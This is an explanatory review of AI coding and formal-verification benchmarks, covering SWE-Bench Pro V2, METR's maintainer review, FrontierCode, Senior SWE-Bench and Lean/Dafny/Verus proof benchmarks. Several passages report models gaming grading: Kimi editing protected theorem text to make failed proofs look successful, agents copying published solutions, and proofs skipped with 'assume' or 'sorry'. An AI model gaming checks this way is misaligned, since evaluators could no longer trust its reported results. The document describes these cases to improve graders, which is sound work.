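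The check by a second engineer shows that someone can pass the tests by following the instructions, but not that the tests catch wrong solutions. In one discarded task, from a tool called flipt, the tests of a new cache covered only error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The engineers wrote almost no new tests and mostly discarded tasks like this one. They found 34, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had reported low-coverage tests in about 69. The two groups may have applied different standards, but V2 probably still contains some tasks that a wrong patch can pass.

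V2 also changes how the benchmark runs. The agent has no internet access except to the model it uses, and the version history no longer contains the fix. The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the agent did on its own machine can affect the result. In a few tasks, a patch passed on the agent's machine but failed in the fresh copy.

### What a score of 99% means

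| System | Scaffold | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
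| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

These scores suggest that many earlier failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the original public set, or about 472 tasks. On V2 it solved about 613, at least 141 more, although V2 has 89 fewer tasks and prevents retrieval. The settings may have differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gain. Results on individual tasks also point to flaws in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repairs to instructions, 18 of them on tasks that every earlier configuration had failed. The frontier systems now all solve 15 of these tasks.

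Part of the increase may come from easier tasks rather than fairer ones. Adding a sentence that states an unguessable requirement makes a task fair, but the sentence can also point out a case that a careful programmer should have noticed unaided. The engineers had to judge which additions were fair, and they couldn't use the blind check to do so.

The repaired benchmark can't rank the top models. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, so their results differ on at most ten. By the paired test described earlier, one of them would then need a lead of more than six tasks, and the actual lead is two. Opus 5's lead of 12 tasks over Kimi K3 passes the test, but the two models used different scaffolds. The differences are larger among lower-ranked models, and Kimi K3's ten-point lead over Claude Haiku 5.5 can help a company choose between cheaper models.

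Dan and colleagues also selected a Hard split of 51 tasks, on which the systems' scores range much more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard ones and Gemini solved 30. The split still barely distinguishes the top four systems, which solved between 45 and 50 of its tasks.

A task qualified for the Hard split if at least two of five model families failed it. As with Aider's exercises, this selection depends on which models took part. Gemini failed fewer V2 tasks than Claude Sonnet 5 overall (about 33 versus about 44), but many more of those in the Hard split (21 versus six). The split's ranking may therefore not hold for other difficult work. The team also edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them, so some may no longer be hard for the original reason.

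V2 can't exclude memorization either, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. Its fixes were public before the evaluated models came out, and blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The repair dealt mainly with test quality, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues needs to be checked separately from exposure in training.

Results from other benchmarks give only a rough idea of how much memorization could matter. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that leaving out tasks it identified as contaminated lowered the success rates of the top ten entries by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other languages. These are relative drops, so the largest drop on Verified would reduce an 80% score to about 71%. The paper gives no such figure for Pro.

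A direct check for memorization would use private code. Scale AI's held-out set would not be enough, because its projects are open source and models may have seen their fixes too. *Real-SWE Benchmark* (Specific Labs, 2026) used code licensed from companies. The leader, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of the tasks, compared with 99.1% on V2. That gap of 60 points can't be used to estimate memorization, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks and they may simply be harder. But it does show that a near-perfect score on V2 doesn't guarantee similar results on a company's own code.

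### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In September 2026, a buyer could find three figures for the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. Morph lists 61.5% on Scale AI's public leaderboard, 51.5% on its commercial set and 89.9% in a developer's own report. V2 adds a fourth, 99.4%. These figures describe different tasks, scaffolds and rules. None is wrong, but people often quote them without saying which they mean.

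Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard score come with an audit trail. It would describe how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the operator did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them.

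OpenAI published the number of broken tasks its audit found in Pro but didn't list them, so nobody outside the company can rescore older results on only the sound tasks, or check whether the 200 tasks from its agent-assisted review are the ones that V2 later repaired. Dan and colleagues come much closer to Ganhotra's standard because they release the repaired tasks and every system's result on each of them.

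Producing an audit trail takes time. The engineers spent 404 hours on V2, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the last two audits. AI judges like those of Aggarwal and Hu could make the first screening much cheaper, though they miss some defects. Publishing the tasks also makes them available as training data, so greater transparency makes a benchmark easier to contaminate. For private tasks, an operator could publish the audit's findings without the code, but buyers would have to trust the auditor.

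## Whether passing code would be accepted by maintainers

A project's maintainers can reject a patch that passes every hidden test. They have to read the code and build on it later, so they also care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether it follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the best evidence on how often maintainers would reject passing patches for SWE-bench Verified.

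METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The main analysis uses only patches that had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally do, but METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR concludes that the maintainers would refuse about half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing.

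### Reviewers refuse human patches too

METR based the adjustment on 47 of the developers' own fixes, which it mixed in with the models' patches. The projects had merged all of these fixes, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches reviewers would merge for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. With this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their pass rates. Without it, the gap was 35 points, and reviewers refused between half and two thirds of the patches that had passed.

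The adjustment is rough. With only 47 patches, the 95% margin for the 68% is about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted score in the example could be from 42% to 62%. The reviewers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which were already part of the projects. The gap between tests and reviewers ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had a single reviewer, who may have been strict.

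Some of the rejected patches did not properly fix the reported problem, and others broke unrelated code. The weak tests described earlier missed these faults. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which tests of the program's behaviour can't detect. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete half the time. The estimates based on the tests were 39 minutes for GPT-5, 35 for Claude Opus 4 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those based on the reviewers' judgments were 2, 4 and 8 minutes, respectively. SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, so these estimates are imprecise. The order of GPT-5 and Opus 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for all three models is much too large to be explained that way.

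The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments. Snorkel AI gives the example of the evaluation tool Harbor, whose maintainer noticed while reviewing a contributor's support for multi-step tasks that each step needed its own health check. METR doesn't claim that models would fail if they could also respond to feedback, and suspects that better prompts alone would fix many of the problems. Some of its other choices favoured the models, since the reviewers disregarded missing tests and METR deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind.

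The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to models from late 2026. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, and most of it disappeared when METR considered only the leading models.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

In June 2026, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark that grades whether maintainers would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A task can combine several pull requests or start from an informal request. Task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the model also receives the project's general guidelines on testing and style.

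For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning reasons to refuse the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check what the program does, and an AI judge reads the code for style. The grader also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the problem. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. Where a task allows many designs, an AI tool adapts the tests to the names used in the patch, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in Verified.

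In one task, from the C++ tool jsonschema, the model must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. The model must use this function for every warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 called it for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines to standard error directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

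Another maintainer might have merged the patch and left a comment. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged, so such disagreements must be common. A fixed list of blockers makes the grading more consistent, but the list reflects one person's judgment.

The task writers also tested their criteria by trying to get a good score with a deliberately wrong solution, and by writing valid but unusual solutions to see whether the grader would reject them. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement from all this, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of accepting wrong patches than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections compared with other leading benchmarks. The comparison was also made before SWE-Bench Pro was repaired.

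### What version 2.0 changed

On the 100 hardest tasks of the first version of FrontierCode, the best model scored 34.3%. By October 2026, the leader scored 54.6% on version 1.1, which gives zero to attempts that looked up the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced a harder set from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. It adds security patches and performance improvements, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. Many criteria now test thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

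| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

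The gap between the best and the worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28. Cognition changed the projects, the criteria and the size of the tasks at once, so we can't tell which change hurt the weaker models most.

Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt that clears every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share of a model's attempts that clear every blocker lies between its score and its score divided by 0.7, which is 45.5% to 65.0% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% to 61.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra may therefore have produced more mergeable patches than Opus, despite its lower score. With 132 tasks, the margin of error could also be as much as eight points either way, so Astra's 14-point lead over Grok 4.7 is better evidence of a real difference than Opus's lead of less than three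 points over Astra.

"Mergeable" also has a stricter meaning here than in the projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks revealed cases the developers had missed. In one task, an AI agent found a security hole in the project's own version. Some merged patches might therefore score zero.

Cognition has an interest in the results, and because the tasks are private, outsiders can't inspect them for bias. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth in the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. The models also may not have run under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists several scaffolds for the earlier version, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and each model's score comes from its best reasoning effort.

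### Tests written to fit each solution

Senior SWE-Bench goes further in adapting tests to the solution. It has 100 tasks, half of them private, based on pull requests from February 2026 or later. The instructions read like a message to a colleague and leave most of the design open, which makes it hard to write tests in advance. For example, when Harbor's contributor added tasks with several steps, he had the program recognize them by a folder named `steps`. A model might reasonably name the folder `phases` instead, and a test that creates a `steps` folder would fail.

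For such tasks, an expert writes a recipe instead of a finished test. In this example, the recipe is to create a task with several steps, then check that they run in order and that Harbor combines their results correctly. After the model submits its patch, a second AI system, the validation agent, reads the patch and turns the recipe into test scripts that use the names the model chose. An AI judge reviews the scripts and can ask for changes. The final scripts run without AI, like ordinary tests.

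This kind of grader can make new mistakes. Because the validation agent sees the solution, it may copy the solution's faults. If a patch runs steps in the wrong order, a test script modelled on it might require that order. The agent can also misunderstand an unusual design and fail a correct patch, or write a strict test on one run and a lenient one on the next. Snorkel AI first assumed a strong coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but found that the agents went wrong in many ways.

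The judge can now discard a trial if the tests are invalid or if the validation agent seems to be helping the solution pass. Snorkel AI reports that this affects less than 5% of trials. Snorkel AI also runs the agent three times on the reference patch, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty patch, which must always fail. This catches gross errors, but if the agent wrongly rejected the reference patch one time in ten, the task would still survive the check with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%. The check also leaves out the patches the agent is most likely to misjudge, which are neither perfect nor empty.

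A patch that passes all these tests counts as a basic solve. To count as a "tasteful" solve, it must also meet a task-specific list of criteria, avoid bloat, and score more than 2 out of 5 for both code quality and fit with the project's practices. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, give these two scores by comparing the patch with an expert's solution.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves |
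|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% |

All these models ran in mini-swe-agent. Gemini 4 Argon leads Opus 4.8 by 12 points on basic solves but trails it by 3 on tasteful ones. A team that merges patches with little editing might therefore prefer Opus 4.8, while one that rewrites them anyway might prefer Gemini. But with only 100 tasks, most gaps in the table are within the margin of error. The judges, which come from Anthropic and OpenAI, may also prefer code that resembles their own.

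### What plain tests do well

A fixed test suite takes few resources to run, gives nearly the same result every time and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Using reviewers or AI judges sacrifices some of each advantage. FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took maintainers more than 6,000 hours. The validation agent typically adds only 6% more tokens and 11% more time to a run, but Snorkel AI acknowledges that the agent's grading is not fully repeatable and recommends another method to anyone who needs identical results.

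Failing a test is also strong evidence against a patch. METR's reviewers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a much higher share of unfair tests, but neither sample was random.

Tests may rank models fairly well even when they overstate how good the models are. Across the 23 models on Senior SWE-Bench's leaderboard, the rank correlation between basic and tasteful solves is about 0.86. That correlation is partly automatic, because every tasteful solve is also a basic one, and it may be weaker on Verified, whose tests are probably worse. Still, ignoring the quality scores would do little harm to a buyer's shortlist, though it would badly mislead someone estimating how many patches a team could merge unchanged, since the best model's rate falls from 62% to 39% when quality is counted.

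A verification team also needs to review code quality, because a proof checker would accept a proof even if no colleague could read it or adapt it when the program changes.

### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis combines several kinds of coding task in its Coding Agent Index. Version 2.1, from November 2026, is the plain average of three benchmarks:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 is the company's own run of Cognition's 132 tasks, with a different AI judge.
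- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks, from repairing databases to scientific computing.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how a codebase works. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and there are more than ten per question on average.

Each system attempts every task three times, and Artificial Analysis averages the results for each task, then averages across tasks. An attempt scores zero if the agent copied a published solution or refused the task on safety grounds. Some agents switch to another model after a refusal. Artificial Analysis counts those attempts as usual, so a system's score can include another model's work.

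Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* also shows each system's average cost and running time per task. The costs are based on the providers' prices per token, although many customers pay for a subscription instead.

As with the Intelligence Index, the order can depend on the weights. Suppose two systems have these scores:

| System | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | Questions | Equal weights | Half the weight on FrontierCode |
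|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 65 | 51 | 52 | 49 |

A scores 10 points higher than B on FrontierCode and an average of 8 points lower on the other two. B therefore leads by two points with equal weights, but A leads by one if FrontierCode counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. If FrontierCode has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, A's lead is 10w − 8(1 − w), which is positive when w is above about 44%. A company that mainly wants patches for an existing project could reasonably choose such a weight.

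Artificial Analysis (2026) uses different weights in version 5 of its general Intelligence Index, giving FrontierCode 15% and Terminal-Bench 10% and leaving out the questions. On the coding portion of that index, A would beat B by 54 to 50.

The index's components also change often. It has had eight versions since May 2026, and the latest replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with 2.0. Going by Cognition's scores, that change alone would lower Kimi K3's index score by about nine points and Opus 5.5's by about three.

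The index has very little to do with formal verification. Judging by their names, two of the Terminal-Bench tasks, `coq-block-bound` and `takens-embedding-lean`, involve the proof tools Coq and Lean. Each counts for 1/198 of the index, so a system that failed both would lose only about one point.

### Beyond a single merge

In all of these benchmarks, someone has already decided that the change is worth making, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a project needs a feature or talk a user out of a bad idea. Senior SWE-Bench leaves more of the design to the model than the others do. For example, the contributor to Harbor could have linked separate runs into a graph, but chose a simple list of steps so that existing tasks would keep working. A model can face the same choice in the benchmark.

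The benchmarks also don't track what happens to a patch after it is graded. The blocker in the `LOG_WARNING()` task is a prediction that inconsistent code will cause trouble later, but nobody checks whether it does. A direct test would have other developers extend the code months later and record how long they took and what broke. METR expects that maintainers could change what they accept in the meantime, as agents write and review more of the code.

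These scores also don't show how a model affects the people who work with it. In 2025, METR reported that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of Verified's tasks on their own. METR considers the result slightly less surprising now that it knows how many passing patches maintainers would refuse. The finding is about early-2025 tools and can't be applied to current ones, but the trial measured people's working time, which none of these leaderboards does. The time column in the Coding Agent Index covers only the agent's run, not the time someone then spends reading and correcting the patch.

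## Benchmarks of formally verified code

Formally verified code has three parts: a specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Some benchmarks score these parts separately, and the scores can differ widely. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,006 programming-contest problems to test models in Rust and its proof checker, Verus. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that passed all the tests for 97.5% of the problems, but when given a correct program and specification, it wrote the proof for only 13.8%.

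### One function in three parts

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a complete answer looks like this:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
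    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `requires` line is a precondition, which the input must satisfy: the list may not be empty. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the result must satisfy: no number in the list is larger than m, and m is in the list. The program starts with the first number, goes through the rest and keeps the largest so far. The `invariant` lines are the proof.

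A first attempt might leave out the last invariant, `m in a`. The program would be the same and still correct, but Dafny would report that it could not prove the second postcondition. Dafny works out what is true after the loop from the invariants and the fact that the loop has ended, without running it. For the list [5, 3, 7], m = 100 would satisfy the first two invariants, since no number in the list is larger, but 100 is not in the list.

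The third invariant rules this out. It holds before the loop, when m is the first number, and each pass preserves it because m either keeps its value or becomes another number from the list. Dafny checks both facts, which completes the proof.

### A score for each part

Xie and colleagues gave ten models a single attempt at each part, without access to Verus. Six of them are shown here.

| Model | Specification | Program from description | Program from specification | Proof | All three parts |
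|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 77.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 80.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.1% | 92.1% | 66.8% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.4% | 82.5% | 43.9% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Models wrote better programs from an English description than from a formal specification, even though the specification is more precise. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because models saw many programming problems in English during training and few in logic.

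The proof scores rise a lot when the model can correct its proofs. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of the programs with one attempt and 20.5% with ten independent attempts. It proved 48.5% when it was given Verus's error messages and could revise its proof up to ten times. A team with a proof checker can therefore gain more from repairing a failed proof than from starting over.

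### The scores of 2024 and 2025

*DafnyBench* (2024) tests only the third part. The model has to add the missing proof annotations, such as the invariants in `Max`, to 782 Dafny programs. In some of them, the specification closely resembles the code, which makes the proof easier.

The best score in June 2024 was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a rerun of the benchmark a year later, in which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%. Almost 97% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the nine models tested, so newer models have little room to improve.

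The vericoding benchmark gives a model a formal specification and requires it to write both the program and the proof. The full collection has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many are machine translations from another language. The tests excluded faulty tasks and a large Lean collection with weaker specifications, which left between 2,166 and 2,361 tasks per language. Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten on a small set of hard arithmetic tasks, and saw the checker's errors after each failure.

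| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row as success rates, but no single model reached them. A team could come close to them only by running all nine models on every task.

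### Why the language matters so much

GPT-5 mini did as well as GPT-5 in Dafny but solved less than a third as many tasks in Lean. A model's score in one proof language is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

Some of the tasks differ between the three languages, which could explain some of the differences in results. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by giving the same 77 classical algorithms equivalent specifications in all three languages. The order of the languages remained the same. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

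One reason is that the tools differ in how much of a proof they find automatically. Dafny and Verus turn the program and its annotations into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove such formulas automatically. The author supplies hints, such as the invariants in `Max`. Lean requires explicit proof steps, as *P³* (2026) notes. A Lean proof for `Max` might use induction, where the author proves that the claim holds for a list with one number, and that if it holds for some list, it still holds when the list gains another number. Lean has commands that fill in many of the routine steps.

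Verus uses the same kind of solver as Dafny, but it also requires a proof that no calculation exceeds the maximum size of a Rust integer. Dafny's ordinary integers have no maximum. Verus also has unlimited integer types, but only for specifications and proofs. In VeriContest, models often copied these types into the executable program, which caused errors even when the algorithm was right.

Training data probably also matters. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Verus is newer than Dafny and offers less code to learn from, and they suspect that models know Lean mainly from mathematics. They did not test either explanation. Their set-up may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because a person writing Lean can always see what remains to be proved, while the models saw this only five times per task.

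Changes to the tools add another difficulty. Bursuc and colleagues wrote 603 Lean tasks for `mvcgen`, then a new feature, and all nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. A model may also refer to a lemma (a proved statement that other proofs can use) by a name that a later version of the library has changed. Benchmarks therefore fix the version of each tool, but they don't all use the same one, so two Lean scores may come from different versions of Lean.

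A team can still consider Lean despite models' low scores in it in 2025, since results have improved greatly. *VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark, also cites Lean's growing use for production code and Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean.

### CLEVER and its faulty specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean. The model first writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In 2025, the best systems completed both stages for one problem, with a limit of ten minutes.

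Sosso, Arora and Spitters tried again in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), with agents that could run Lean as they worked. The agents had one attempt at each step, with a time limit of one hour, or four hours for Kimi.

| Model | Program proved, all 161 references | Program proved, 78 sound references | Whole process, CLEVER's rule (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 | 55 |
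| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 | 35 |

Bursuc and colleagues used the same 161 specifications for part of their Lean test, where GPT-5 solved 3.7%. GPT-5.4 later solved 65%, but with a different scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

Scores by CLEVER's own rule were much lower, mainly because 80 of its 161 reference specifications contained errors. Sosso and colleagues found these errors, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. One common error was to write "and" where the specification needed "if ... then". For example, a specification meant to say that if a list isn't empty, the result is in it might instead say that the list isn't empty and the result is in it. No program can satisfy that specification when given an empty list.

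Another four problems were infeasible because of defects outside the reference specification. Two depended on open conjectures in number theory, one of them about the Collatz sequence. For 13 more problems, the English description was ambiguous, and the models' specifications never matched the reference specification. Sosso and colleagues instead let the models prove programs against specifications the models had written, and accepted any specification that was a reasonable reading of the description. Claude then succeeded on 151 of 157 feasible problems over two runs. The models themselves judged which specifications were reasonable, though the researchers checked Claude's judgments.

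A proof of equivalence can also be worthless. If P is the model's specification and Q the reference, CLEVER requires a proof of

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)).

Two specifications P and Q count as equivalent if every function that meets either one on all inputs also meets the other. If no function can meet P and none can meet Q, they are equivalent by this definition, however different they are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend also requiring a program that meets each specification, which would rule out such cases.

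VERINA has 189 Lean tasks and covers the same three parts, but it checks most specifications with tests rather than proofs of equivalence. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues tested only the proof part, on the 183 VERINA tasks they considered correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 136, and Numina-Lean-Agent, a scaffold built around Claude Code, solved 159. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved 132, or 72%. Harmonic had announced a score of 96.8% for Aristotle in 2025, according to the references of *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). The two tests may have used different versions of Aristotle or different limits, so neither figure can be taken as Aristotle's general success rate.

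### Correct proofs of the wrong specification

A sound proof checker does not accept a false proof of the stated specification, but the specification can be too weak, like the one for `incr_list` that covered only the length. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. Dafny accepts a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] because it meets this specification.

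Some programs that count as verified have no specification of the result. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. For those programs, Dafny checked things such as whether the program stops, not whether it returns the right answer.

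Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. This criterion is too strict a measure of useful proofs, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference. The postconditions in `Max`, for example, would fail it.

Their own system requires the reference, but this does not guarantee a correct specification either. Of the programs it had verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% failed on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. Specifications that missed part of the task are a likely cause of these failures, although faulty tests or errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also produce them. *AxDafny* (2026) likewise runs verified programs against ordinary tests, which takes little effort and can find some of these errors.

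Another check is whether the specification rejects a wrong answer. For `Max`, such a negative test might pair the list [5, 3, 7] with the result 0. Xie and colleagues built a tool that turns most postconditions into runnable programs and tested them on a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem. The tool exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in their own benchmark. In one problem, the program should return the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original specification also accepted positions −9 and −8.

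*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check inside Dafny. The check adds a statement that should be false and runs Dafny again. If Dafny can still prove everything, the specification needs revision. Neither check helps with a requirement that nobody thought to test.

Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of successful answers from the vericoding benchmark. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. The proofs for these specifications were still valid, but they solved a different task from the one intended.

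### Catching skipped proofs

Proof tools let programmers postpone part of a proof while they work on the rest. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the checker accept a claim without proof. After `assume(false)`, the checker accepts anything, because every claim follows from a contradiction. Lean has `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Graders have to reject answers that still contain these commands. For Verus, Xie and colleagues use the option `--no-cheating`, which also disallows functions that Verus would otherwise trust without checking.

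A Lean proof can also depend on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other lemmas. A skipped proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`, even if the `sorry` is in another file. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a strict rule that allows only three standard axioms.

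The model might instead change what it has to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited protected parts of the file, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. This sometimes made a failed attempt look successful, so Sosso and colleagues had their software restore the original text. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compares each theorem with the original both as text and after Lean has processed it.

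The second comparison is necessary because a theorem's meaning can change while its text stays the same. In Lean's mathematics library, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and nothing in the set is larger. Lwin points out that a model could redefine `IsGreatest` to mean only that the number belongs to the set. A theorem about the largest number would look the same, but any number from the set would satisfy it. Lwin's grader therefore rejects new definitions that change the meaning of a name in the theorem.

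### Whole projects

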